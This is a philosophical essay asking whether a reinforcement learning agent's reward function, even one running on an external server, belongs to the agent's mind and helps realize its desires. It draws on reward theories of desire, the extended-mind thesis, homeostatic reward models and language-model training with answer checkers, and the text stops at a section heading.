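# Extended-mind arguments for counting the reward function as part of a reinforcement learning agent

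## Reward functions, desire and the extended mind

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error, guided by a number that scores what has just happened. The rule or program that assigns this number is the reward function. Engineers usually treat the reward function as part of the task, and therefore as outside the agent.

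Two ideas from the philosophy of mind make that placement less obvious. One is a theory of desire, due mainly to the philosophers Tim Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, on which to want something is to treat it as a reward. The other is the extended-mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a mind, not just aids to it. If both are right, a reward function that runs on a computer in another building might belong to the agent it trains, and might even be part of what makes it true that the agent wants anything. The two ideas developed in separate literatures, though, and no publication seems to combine them into an argument about reward functions. The links between them are therefore a reconstruction, and are probably the weakest part of the argument.

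### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step, the agent receives information about the state of its environment, and its policy selects an action. The environment changes in response. The reward function then assigns a number, called the reward signal, to what has just happened. A learning rule uses this signal to adjust the agent so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

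The agent's objective is the total over time, which can mean giving up some reward now for more later. The usual formula for that total, called the return, is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, quotes the field's "reward hypothesis", on which everything we mean by an agent's goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. That is a strong claim, and one need not accept it to see why a philosopher who wonders what an artificial agent wants might start with the reward function.

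The word "reward" can mean several things that are easily confused. Suppose a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Picking up a can is the rewarded event. The rule that assigns 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue is the reward function, and the dispute about where the agent ends concerns this rule. The 1 that reaches the learner after it picks up a can is the reward signal. Psychologists mostly use "reward" for the object or event, such as food that an animal will work for, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward is the number. The event, the rule and the number need not be in the same place, since the can is in the office, the rule may be in a program anywhere, and the number ends up in the learner's memory.

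Reward also differs from value, which is the reward an agent can expect to collect from some point on. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee. A learning agent estimates value from experience, but it doesn't learn the reward function, which the designer normally writes in advance.

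Textbooks place the reward function outside the agent because an agent must not be able to change it at will. They do this even when the reward is computed inside the robot's or animal's body, and they also count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment. Haas finds the external placement unproblematic for machine learning, where the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, but much harder to apply to animals, for whom nobody plays the researcher's role.

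### The docking robot

A robot with only two options is a simple example that has all of these parts. On each trial it either docks with its charger or wanders. Its reward function gives 1 for docking and 0 for wandering. For each option, the robot stores an estimate, Q, of the reward that option brings, starting at 0. After each trial, it changes the estimate for the option it took from Q to Q + 0.5(r − Q), where r is the reward signal it just received. It usually takes the option with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, so it keeps trying both.

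The first docking raises the estimate for docking from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. After n dockings the estimate is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The estimate for wandering stays at 0 however often the robot wanders, so a single docking is enough to tip the policy towards the charger. The gap r − Q between the reward received and the reward expected drives each change. This gap halves with every docking (1, then 0.5, then 0.25), while the reward remains 1.

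In version A, the reward function runs on a chip in the robot. In version B, it runs on a laboratory's server, which sends back a 1 when the robot reports that it has docked. If the connection is quick and never fails, and the random choices are the same, the two robots have the same rewards, estimates and actions on every trial. Both keep their estimates and policy on board, and they differ only in where the reward is computed.

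### Desire as a matter of reward

Whether that difference bears on what the robot wants depends on what desire is. Desires move people to act and incline them to feel joy when they get what they want. They also seem to be connected to learning from reward. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) sorts naturalistic theories by which of these facts they treat as the essence of desire and which they treat as ordinary consequences of having one.

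The action-based theory of desire is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire. On this theory, if Nora desires tea, that is because she is disposed to get herself some, and her happy thoughts about tea are inessential. Applied to the docking robot, the theory gives the server no role. The trained robot's disposition to dock lies in its estimates and its policy, which are on board in both versions. A pleasure-based theory gives the server no obvious role either. The robot would need a capacity for enjoyment, which nothing in the set-up provides, and moving a short program from a chip to a server would not provide it.

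The action theory has well-known problems, however. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, begins from Warren Quinn's case of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Haas lists further difficulties, including people who act out of duty and people who have desires about the past. A fan can want her team to have won yesterday, but she can't be disposed to do anything about it now.

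Schroeder's alternative appeared in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Arpaly developed it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). In their formula, as Pober quotes it, to have an intrinsic desire that P is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward, in their technical sense, is whatever triggers the kind of learning that strengthens or weakens a tendency to behave in some way. It need not take any effort to obtain. To constitute P as a reward is to have a reward system in which P triggers this learning. Schroeder's earlier wording, which Haas quotes, adds that the creature must use a capacity to perceive or think that P in making P a reward. So the theory requires both a capacity to represent P and a link from that capacity to the production of reward signals.

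Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate this with Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner approaches, he takes a matching step back, she smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, on their theory he wanted the smile or what it signified, most likely her approval, whether or not he would have said so beforehand.

Two limits on the theory matter for machines. First, it covers only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, and leaves aside desires such as wanting to take the bus because that is better for the environment. Second, it is mainly about standing desires, which a person keeps while asleep, rather than occurrent desires, such as the one that gets somebody out of a chair to fetch cake. A standing desire cannot be a burst of activity. Schroeder describes it as a way the reward system is organized,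 so that representing P, if it happens, will contribute to a reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the wiring is there whether or not anyone presses the switch. The docking robot has something similar. By the tenth docking, the gap r − Q has almost vanished and the robot has hardly anything left to learn, but the arrangement that turns "docked" into 1 is the same as on the first trial.

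The theory's method explains why location matters. Arpaly and Schroeder start from the causal role that everybody associates with desire, look for the system that fills it in humans and other animals, and identify desires with states of that system, much as chemists identified water with H₂O. Schroeder's candidate in mammals is a circuit that includes the ventral tegmental area, part of the substantia nigra and the basal ganglia, though Pober notes that some neuroscientists doubt whether these structures compute reward. The reward system is defined functionally, by its inputs, its outputs and the computation that connects them, so the theory does not obviously exclude systems that are not made of neurons. Tan (2019), in the undergraduate thesis *Can Machines Have Desires?*, applies this reasoning to actor-critic learners, which have one component that chooses actions and another that predicts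 reward. Tan argues that they could have desires without emotions or any disposition towards bodily movement, provided that they can represent the desired object as a reward.

It is doubtful that the docking robot meets that proviso, since its whole representation of docking may be one bit that flips when the charger makes contact. Suppose one bit is enough. In version A, the link from the bit to the reward signal is on the chip, while in version B it is on the server. If the desire to dock consists in that link, one can say either that the robot in version B has no such desire, although it behaves exactly like its twin, or that its desire is partly in the server room. Both claims sound odd. One reply is that the robot's own response to the incoming 1 makes docking a reward, and that the server is more like a sense organ that delivers the 1. That reply has some force, but it makes the theory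 depend on the machinery that learns from a number instead of the rule that picks out certain events, and this machinery would respond to a 1 in the same way if the server sent it for wandering.

A dispute among the reward theorists also bears on this. They share a model in which the brain's reward system tracks received and expected reward and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to received reward, while Pober ties it to expected reward and offers two cases. Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child; as an adult he unwraps one with his mouth watering, bites, and finds it far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desire depends on received reward, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could soften this by saying that Marge wanted things that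 taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs were among them. Pober still finds the result backwards, and most readers will probably agree with him about Homer.

Pober's main argument is about timing and does not depend on these intuitions. Desires are supposed to cause people to pursue things, so they have to be active before the thing arrives, but received reward registers only on arrival. Pober draws on a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. Early in training, the learning signal occurred when the juice arrived. Later it occurred when the light blinked, and the juice, by then fully expected, produced no further signal.

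Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea, because a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies that a desire and a prediction can have the same representational content and differ in what the agent should do with it. If I believe that tomorrow will be sunny and I wake to cloud, I should give up the belief, but the cloud gives me no such reason to stop wanting sun. Haas proposes a third version, on which an organism desires P when it attributes either reward or expected value to P, below the level of conscious thought. Her version therefore includes instrumental desires, such as wanting to grind the beans.

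The choice between these versions of the theory affects how much of the docking robot's desire is inside the robot, though none of the four philosophers behind them draws this consequence. The robot's nearest counterpart to expected reward is the estimate Q, which is on board whether the reward function runs on the robot or on the server. If Pober is right, most of what makes up the desire to dock is therefore inside the robot in both cases, and the reward function looks more like a teacher of desires than a part of one. The function may keep some role, since Pober's account of the standing state still refers to things that are directly rewarding, as well as to the cues that predict them. The case for placing desire partly on the server is clearest on Arpaly and Schroeder's original theory and gets weaker the more closely a theory ties desire to prediction.

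### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that some things outside the body can be part of a mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which falling shapes have to fit into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio, whose measurements they cite, found that a mental rotation of 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds and a physical one about 300, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, before deciding where to put it. If a neural implant did the same rotation, most people would count its work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general claim, which philosophers now call the parity principle,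 is that an external process is cognitive if we would readily call it cognitive if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers call their position active externalism because the external item interacts with the person in the present, as part of a loop. If the item changes while everything inside the person stays the same, the person's behaviour may change completely. The server in version B is in such a loop while the robot learns. If the rewards are swapped after three dockings, so that wandering earns 1 and docking earns 0, one more docking lowers the estimate for docking from 0.875 to 0.4375, and one wandering raises the estimate for wandering to 0.5. The robot then favours wandering. The swap affects behaviour through learning, however, so its effect is delayed by a trial or two.

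The Tetris example concerns processing. For mental states, Clark and Chalmers compare two people, Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She already believed this before she recalled it; it was a standing belief, stored in memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record new information and look it up when he needs it. He hears about the exhibition, reads "53rd Street" in the notebook and walks there. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the information was reliably available to guide what he did, and they think this role is what makes information a belief.

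Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, which they think takes "one step too many". Explanations of nearly everything Otto does would then have to mention the notebook, which is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because he once wrote that address in his notebook by mistake. Any difference between his beliefs and Otto's has to lie in the notebooks. Clark and Chalmers also set conditions for a notebook to count, based on how constantly Otto uses it, how easily he can get at it and how far he trusts it.

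Otto's case is about belief, and his notebook plays no part in his desire to see the exhibition. Clark and Chalmers come nearest to extended desire when they suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They add in parentheses that one might construe this as extended desire, but they do not develop the idea. Still, their reasoning is about states with a characteristic role in explaining action, and they mention desires alongside beliefs as such states. A standing desire, as Schroeder describes it, also resembles Inga's standing belief in the relevant way, since both persist when nothing is happening in consciousness. Extending their reasoning to desire is reasonable but needs a separate argument.

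### Two conclusions to keep apart

An extended-mind argument could be used to conclude either that the reward function is part of the agent's cognitive system or that it helps to realize the agent's desires, meaning that its operation is part of what makes it true that the agent has them. The second conclusion needs more support than the first.

Clark and Chalmers make much the same distinction. After arguing for extended processing, they concede that everything so far is compatible with the view that beliefs, desires and other mental states depend on the brain alone. They introduce Otto because the Tetris case cannot settle whether that view is right. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious part of their argument to be the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. One can accept that pressing the rotation button in Tetris is part of working out whether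 a shape fits without accepting that the button is part of any of the player's beliefs or desires.

A reader could therefore accept that the server in version B belongs to the robot's cognitive system, because it does a necessary part of the learning, and still deny that it helps realize the robot's desires. Someone who holds the action theory would say this, and someone who follows Pober could say something close to it. To show that the server does help realize a desire, the argument needs a reward-based theory that ties desire to the reward function as well as to the estimates the agent learns from it. The robot must also represent docking in a way that satisfies the theory, and the argument needs an answer to the suggestion that the server merely supplies an input. Only this last requirement has much to do with the server being outside the robot. The others apply equally to the chip in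 version A, and if the chip plays no part in realizing a desire to dock, the extended-mind thesis gives no reason to think that the server does.

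## Where reward is computed in animals and in machines

An argument that an external reward function is part of an agent has to compare it with an internal one. Clark and Chalmers could compare Otto's notebook with Inga's memory because everybody agrees that Inga's memory is in her head. Comparing reward functions takes more preparation because it isn't obvious whether animals have anything that does the job of the docking robot's program or, if they do, which parts of the body do it.

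### Food arrives without a number

When a monkey presses a lever for juice, the juice stimulates its tongue and later changes its blood, but the monkey receives no separate reward signal from outside. Standard models give the agent a channel reserved for reward, whereas animals probably have only their ordinary senses. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple is a sensation like others, and the animal has to work out what the apple is worth.

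In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a human player sees the score on the screen and can be indifferent to it. An artificial agent receives each change in the score directly as its reward signal, and its learning rule responds to that number whatever else is happening.

The value of a thing also depends on the state of whoever gets it. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one, and perhaps nothing to a committed vegetarian. One could keep the standard model by treating hunger as part of the environment, external to the learner like the hamburger. Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes, which hardly seem to be features of the external world. But much of this difficulty goes away if "environment" means everything outside the part of the brain that learns from reward.

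### Reward as a fall in distance

The most explicit account of how a body could produce a reward signal comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. A body has to keep variables such as temperature, water and glucose near certain levels, which physiologists call set points. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's drive as its distance from these set points:

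D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the animal's whole internal state, hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows with the deviation. If eating something changes the internal state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With a single variable and n and m both equal to 1, drive is the distance between the animal's level and its set point. If the set point is 10 and the level is 6, the drive is 4. A meal raises the level to 9, the drive falls to 1, and the reward is 4 − 1 = 3. If the animal then eats an identical meal, its level rises to 12, the drive rises to 2, and the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Identical meals produce different rewards, so the reward can't be a property of the food.

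With these exponents, a starving animal gets no more reward from a mouthful than a slightly hungry one, which is wrong for real animals. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for one variable is the square of its distance from its set point. A meal that takes the animal from 6 to 9 then lowers the drive from 16 to 1, a reward of 15, while the same amount of food at level 7 lowers it from 9 to 0, a reward of 9. Thirst also reduces the reward of food, as experiments on competing needs suggest it should. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, an animal that collects the most reward possible also keeps its total (discounted) deviation from the set points as small as possible.

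Dopamine neurons, which seem to carry the brain's learning signal, respond to unexpected food immediately, long before digestion has changed anything in the blood. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate. They apply this to an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and made a yellow one deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they had drunk enough. The second group never switched, although each peck would have brought them just as much water. If the estimate depends on taste, the estimated benefit of water through a tube is zero. By the same reasoning, saccharin should be rewarding because it tastes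 nourishing, even though it isn't.

The formula probably covers only part of animal reward. Animals eat appetising food even after they have met their needs, and to reproduce this Keramati and Gutkin have to add a term for tastiness that is independent of drive. Much of their evidence comes from simulations that reproduce known behaviour, and other formulas might reproduce the same behaviour.

The anatomy is useful even if the exact formula is wrong. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, responds to hormones whose levels in the blood reflect stored fat, available carbohydrate and hunger. Some of its neurons project to the ventral tegmental area, where they excite dopamine neurons. The hormones also act on those dopamine neurons directly. Ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites them, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. So a rat's reward function, if it has one, depends on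 the tongue and the bloodstream as well as on several parts of the brain. One could reply that the hormones are only inputs to a calculation that takes place in the brain. The docking robot's server prompted much the same reply, so evidently it can be difficult to separate a process from its inputs even within an animal's body.

### The internal environment

In the usual textbook diagram, a "critic" in the environment produces the rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider this seriously misleading for animals. They draw the organism as a larger box containing both the learning agent and an "internal environment", which includes the critic. The critic turns sensations from the outside world into rewards. On this view all rewards are internal, including the reward for eating an apple.

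Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a reinforcement learning agent as the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, and warns against thinking of it as the entire animal or robot. An animal's reward function is therefore outside the learner but inside the organism. An engineer who puts the reward function outside the agent is talking about the learner, which is compatible with the function being part of the larger system that a philosopher might call the agent.

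Barto does not settle where the larger system ends. He relies on a common-sense notion of the organism's boundary and admits that the boundary may be hard to define. By common sense, the chip in version A of the docking robot is part of the robot's internal environment, and the server in version B is not. A defender of the extended-mind thesis would want a reason for drawing the boundary at the casing, which Barto does not offer because he has other purposes.

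If animals have a built-in reward function, the obvious candidate for its source is evolution. Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a search problem. They take a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it. The agent learns only from reward and never receives the fitness score.

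In their first experiment, simulated agents lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another, at locations that varied between environments. An agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

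Many of these functions did better than any function based only on hunger, the one thing that counted towards fitness. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being neither, and 1 for being fed but thirsty. A hungry agent therefore received a penalty of 0.04 for also being thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some other functions rewarded being free of thirst so highly that agents stayed that way for much longer but did not eat often enough.

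The second experiment tested 54,000 reward functions in an environment with two boxes. A closed box could contain food, and the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, no food appeared until step 10,000 of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward tracked only fitness had to start learning at that point.

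These results are good evidence that the reward function that best serves a goal can differ from the goal itself, so what a reward function was selected for and what it rewards are separate questions. The results are not evidence about whether the reward function is located inside the agent, because hunger, thirst, reward and the grid were all parts of a simulation, and moving the reward code to another file would not have changed any of the scores. The reasons for calling an animal's reward function internal come from biology.

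### Candidates for a human reward function

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning what else is valuable. The word "innate" is needed because learned values also influence later learning. Someone who has learned to value a sound that predicts food can then learn to value whatever predicts the sound, but the sound isn't part of the reward function. Butlin lists food, sex and some social interactions as having positive value, and injury and illness as having negative value. The list excludes ice cream, books and particular friendships because people have to learn to value them.

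A disposition need not correspond to a separate device. A person could be disposed to treat food as valuable without any single part of the brain assigning it a number. The definition can also be applied to the docking robot, though Butlin does not discuss such cases. In version B, the robot without its server is disposed to learn from any 1 it receives, but only the robot and server together are disposed to treat docking as valuable.

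Butlin doubts whether humans have reward functions. Many researchers believe that people learn values through several systems, which might not share a reward function, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice. If either doubt is justified, there is no single human reward function to compare with a server.

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also acquire set points during their lives. If a school student decides to become a lawyer, studying for her exams becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. As with food, the reward is her earlier distance from the goal minus her later distance. Because her own goals enter into the calculation, her reward function looks much more like part of her mind than a fixed list of foods and injuries does.

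Their evidence includes an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to how many they had of the less numerous animal, so a player with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Players' choices depended on both how many animals were on offer and how unbalanced the zoo was, and activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. This fits the proposal but isn't strong support for it, because balancing the zoo also earned money, so someone who only wanted the money would have paid attention to the imbalance too.

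De Font-Reaulx (2026) objects to both views in *Evidentialism about Reward*. If the only basic rewards are innate ones such as food and sex, science and love become mere means to them. If we are after the reward signal itself, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Appealing to acquired goals avoids these results but raises the question of how people acquire them. Acquiring them looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

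De Font-Reaulx defends an alternative in which a reward signal is evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. The mind uses reward signals to estimate basic value, much as it uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, and it tries to obtain more basic value. A reward signal from a button would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. Other evidence can also change the estimate. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything unpleasant. De Font-Reaulx presented this view in a talk, and it isn't yet clear what observation would distinguish a mind that estimates basic value from one that just learns from reward signals in a complicated way.

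If he is right, whatever produces the reward signal works rather like a sense organ, which strengthens the suggestion that the docking robot's server only supplies an input. The student's acquired goals suggest otherwise, since the standard she measures her progress against is plausibly one of the things she wants. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, treats evolved mechanisms and acquired set points as compatible, and assumes only that minds somehow assign rewards to what they sense, below the level of conscious thought. The evidence may not yet support a stronger assumption. This one is enough to support the claim that animals produce their own reward signals, but it doesn't establish that the process that produces them is part of what an animal wants.

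### Games, batteries, buttons and answer checkers

Reward is easier to trace in machines than in animals, because an engineer can usually point to the lines of code that assign it. But those lines can run in very different places.

Ms. Pac-Man normally runs on an emulator, a program that imitates an old games machine. When the character eats a pellet, the emulator raises the score by 10, and the training software passes that increase to the agent as its reward. The emulator also moves the ghosts and draws the maze, so the reward function is as external to the agent as the ghosts are. The game's makers wrote the scoring rule for human players, long before anyone trained an agent on the game.

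People also disagree about what counts as the model in simulated tasks like this. Tan uses the example of CartPole, in which a program moves a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. Tan describes a critic inside the model that both predicts the reward and computes the "actual reward" from information about the pole's new state after each move. Barto separates two critics that Tan treats as one. The adaptive critic, which learns to predict reward, is inside the learning agent, and the critic that supplies the primary reward is in the agent's environment. Common practice follows Barto's division. In Gym, a widely used collection of practice tasks, the program that simulates CartPole returns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and the learner only has to compare that reward with its prediction.

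The difference affects Tan's conclusion that such a model can have desires, because that conclusion requires the model to represent an upright pole as a reward. If the task program converts "pole upright" into 1, the learner by itself lacks part of the link between the pole and the reward signal. Tan could put the reward function inside the learner, or count the task program as part of the system that has the desire. An extended-mind argument would try to justify roughly the second option.

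A robot that monitors its own battery is closer to an animal. If its set point is a charge of 100 per cent and it charges from 60 to 90, its distance from the set point falls from 40 to 10, and the simplest version of Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives a reward of 30. The sensor and the subtraction are inside the casing but outside the learning component, as in Barto's picture of an organism. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) takes a similar approach with artificial agents and counts processes within the body as part of the learner's environment. The robot's arrangement is easier to change than a rat's, however, because an engineer chose the set point and could move the subtraction to a server if the robot transmitted its charge.

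Suppose that a trainer watches the robot and presses a button whenever it docks neatly. The button sends a 1, but the trainer judges which dockings are neat. She may consider things the robot can't sense, such as a scratch on the wall, and she may let a clumsy attempt pass late in the afternoon. If there is a reward function here at all, it is her disposition to press the button. An argument that counts the reward function as part of the robot's mind would therefore count part of the trainer's mind as part of the robot's.

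The most practically important set-up today is training language models, the programs behind chatbots, on problems whose answers another program can check. The model might write eight answers to the same mathematics problem. The checker compares the final result of each with a stored solution and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of one common method, the training software subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the model to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. For programming problems, the checker can run the model's code against a set of tests. A checker that compares only final results will also give 1 for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

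The model does not have to receive the reward as input. The reward goes to the training software, which changes the model, so the learner in Barto's sense is the model and that software together. After training, developers can release the model with a frozen policy, without the checker or the training software. The released model can still solve mathematics problems with no reward function running anywhere. A rat, by contrast, still has its hypothalamus after it has learned where the food is, and the battery robot still has its sensor.

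## The parity argument, premise by premise

A rat's hypothalamus and a laboratory's server can both help turn events into reward signals, but only the hypothalamus is inside the learner's body. Clark and Chalmers proposed the parity principle to address such differences in location. Under this principle, a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it does something that, "were it done in the head, we would have no hesitation in recognizing" as cognitive. An argument about reward functions can start from this principle, but how much the argument proves depends on how one reads the principle.

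### Two readings of the principle

On the more modest reading, the principle guards against prejudice about location. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls it a rule of thumb and extends the Tetris example, in which one player rotates shapes by pressing a button and another uses an implant. He adds a Martian whose species naturally has the implant's machinery. Nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental, so it would be awkward to deny that the implant's are, and the button triggers the same computation as the implant. On this reading, the principle rules out location as a reason for denying that a process is cognitive, but it doesn't define what makes a process cognitive.

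Chalmers states this reading more precisely in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). If a state plays the same causal role as a mental state, we should presume that it is mental too, unless an opponent can point to a relevant difference beyond its being outside the head.

The more demanding reading requires the external thing to function like an internal counterpart. Clark and Chalmers encourage this reading when they write that the notebook plays for Otto the role that memory plays for Inga. Colombetti and Roberts (2014), in *Extending the extended mind*, think this reading compares the wrong things. They instead compare Inga's memory with Otto and his notebook together, and ask whether the combined system does something we would readily call remembering. This change helps the case for reward functions. A server that returns a 1 has little in common with a hypothalamus,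 but the robot and the server together do at least one thing a rat does, which is to go back to whatever earned a reward.

### The argument

The argument below is a reconstruction. Its claim about location comes from Clark and Chalmers, and its theory of desire comes from Arpaly and Schroeder. The comparison between animals and machines comes from neither pair.

1. The process by which an animal evaluates reward is part of the animal's cognitive system.
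2. An external reward function does for a machine what that process does for an animal.
3. If two processes do the same thing, the fact that one of them happens outside the body is no reason to leave it out of the cognitive system.
4. Therefore, the external reward function is part of the machine's cognitive system.

To get from there to desire, the argument needs a theory on which the reward function matters to what an agent wants:

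5. To have an intrinsic desire for something is to have a reward system in which representing that thing contributes to a reward signal.
6. In a machine with an external reward function, that function is part of the link between the representation and the signal.
7. Therefore, the external reward function helps to realize the machine's desires.

The conclusion about desire depends on the conclusion about the cognitive system, because a server that isn't part of the robot's reward system can hardly be part of how that system works.

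On Chalmers's version of the principle, even the first conclusion is only a presumption that holds until somebody finds a relevant difference between the external function and the animal's own evaluation, and there are several candidates for such a difference.

### Two robots with the same estimates

The docking robot is the best evidence for the claim about location. Its successive estimates for docking are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 whether the reward function is on the chip (version A) or on the server (version B), and given the same random choices, its actions are the same too. So if the reward function is part of the robot's cognitive system in version A, anyone who wants to exclude it in version B needs a reason other than its location.

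Although the numbers match, the chip's function may not be cognitive. Two pumps, one in a cellar and one in a garden, can move the same amount of water without either of them thinking.

Chalmers is confident that the extended-mind thesis survives most objections, but he admits in the foreword that there is one principled reason to resist it. It is natural to hold that the world affects the mind through perception and the mind affects the world through action, so whatever comes before perception or after action is not mental. On this view, Otto's notebook is not part of his mind because he has to see it to read it, whereas Inga doesn't have to see her memory.

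This objection seems weaker for reward than for notebooks. In the standard set-up, the reward signal goes straight to the learning rule and is not one of the agent's observations. The rule changes the estimate without the robot having to recognise or interpret the number. In this respect, the server in version B is more like Inga's memory than Otto's notebook is. However, the robot has to report that it has docked, and one could call that report an action.

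Chalmers responds that the answer may depend on what we want to explain. It is natural to explain Otto's walking north by his belief about where the museum is, and his reaching for his notebook by the fact that he didn't know where it was. Similarly, we have to mention the reward function to explain why the robot came to prefer the charger. But the estimate of 0.875 is enough to explain why it is heading for the charger now, and the reward function then looks like part of the robot's history. This is equally true of version A, so it doesn't count against the server in particular. It suggests that the reward function is easier to place in the robot's learning than in its motivation.

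### Moving the reward function on paper

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts reward in the environment, which some researchers think is wrong. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that reward belongs in the agent, and credits the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii with putting the same view better on X. According to the post, no animal has direct access to its environment. A brain receives spikes from neurons and has to infer what is out there. It constructs colour, for example, from sensory data. On this view, the agent must also infer reward, by observing how the world has changed, so the mechanism that does this should be part of the agent.

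This is plausible for animals. It helps the parity argument a little, because inferring what an apple is worth sounds more like cognition than receiving a number does. But it is not an argument that a server can be part of a robot, because the post recommends putting the reward mechanism inside the agent, while the parity argument is about reward functions that remain outside it.

It is also easy to adopt the recommendation without changing anything except the diagram. In the usual version, the environment returns a new state and a reward:

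environment → (s′, r)

In the redrawn version, it returns only the state, and the agent applies the reward function to the state it was in, the action it took and the state that resulted:

environment → s′, and then the agent computes r = R(s, a, s′)

If the docking robot docks three times, the rewards are 1, 1 and 1 on either diagram, and the estimates are also the same. Redrawing the diagram changes neither the program nor the server it runs on, so it cannot show that the server is part of the robot's mind. For the same reason, the textbook diagram is not evidence that the server is outside the robot's mind. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook the post quotes, place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, a reason that concerns how engineers set problems.

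Moving the reward function into the agent does make a difference in some cases. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes the usual source of reward as a function, programmed by a person, of the agent's observations and actions. The agent already has all the inputs to such a function, so putting the function inside it adds no information. But a program that checks a language model's answers also uses a stored solution, so an agent that includes the checker contains the answers to the problems it is supposed to solve. It is hard to describe the reward as something the model infers, because the model lacks the information it would need to infer it.

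### Whether reward evaluation is cognitive even in the head

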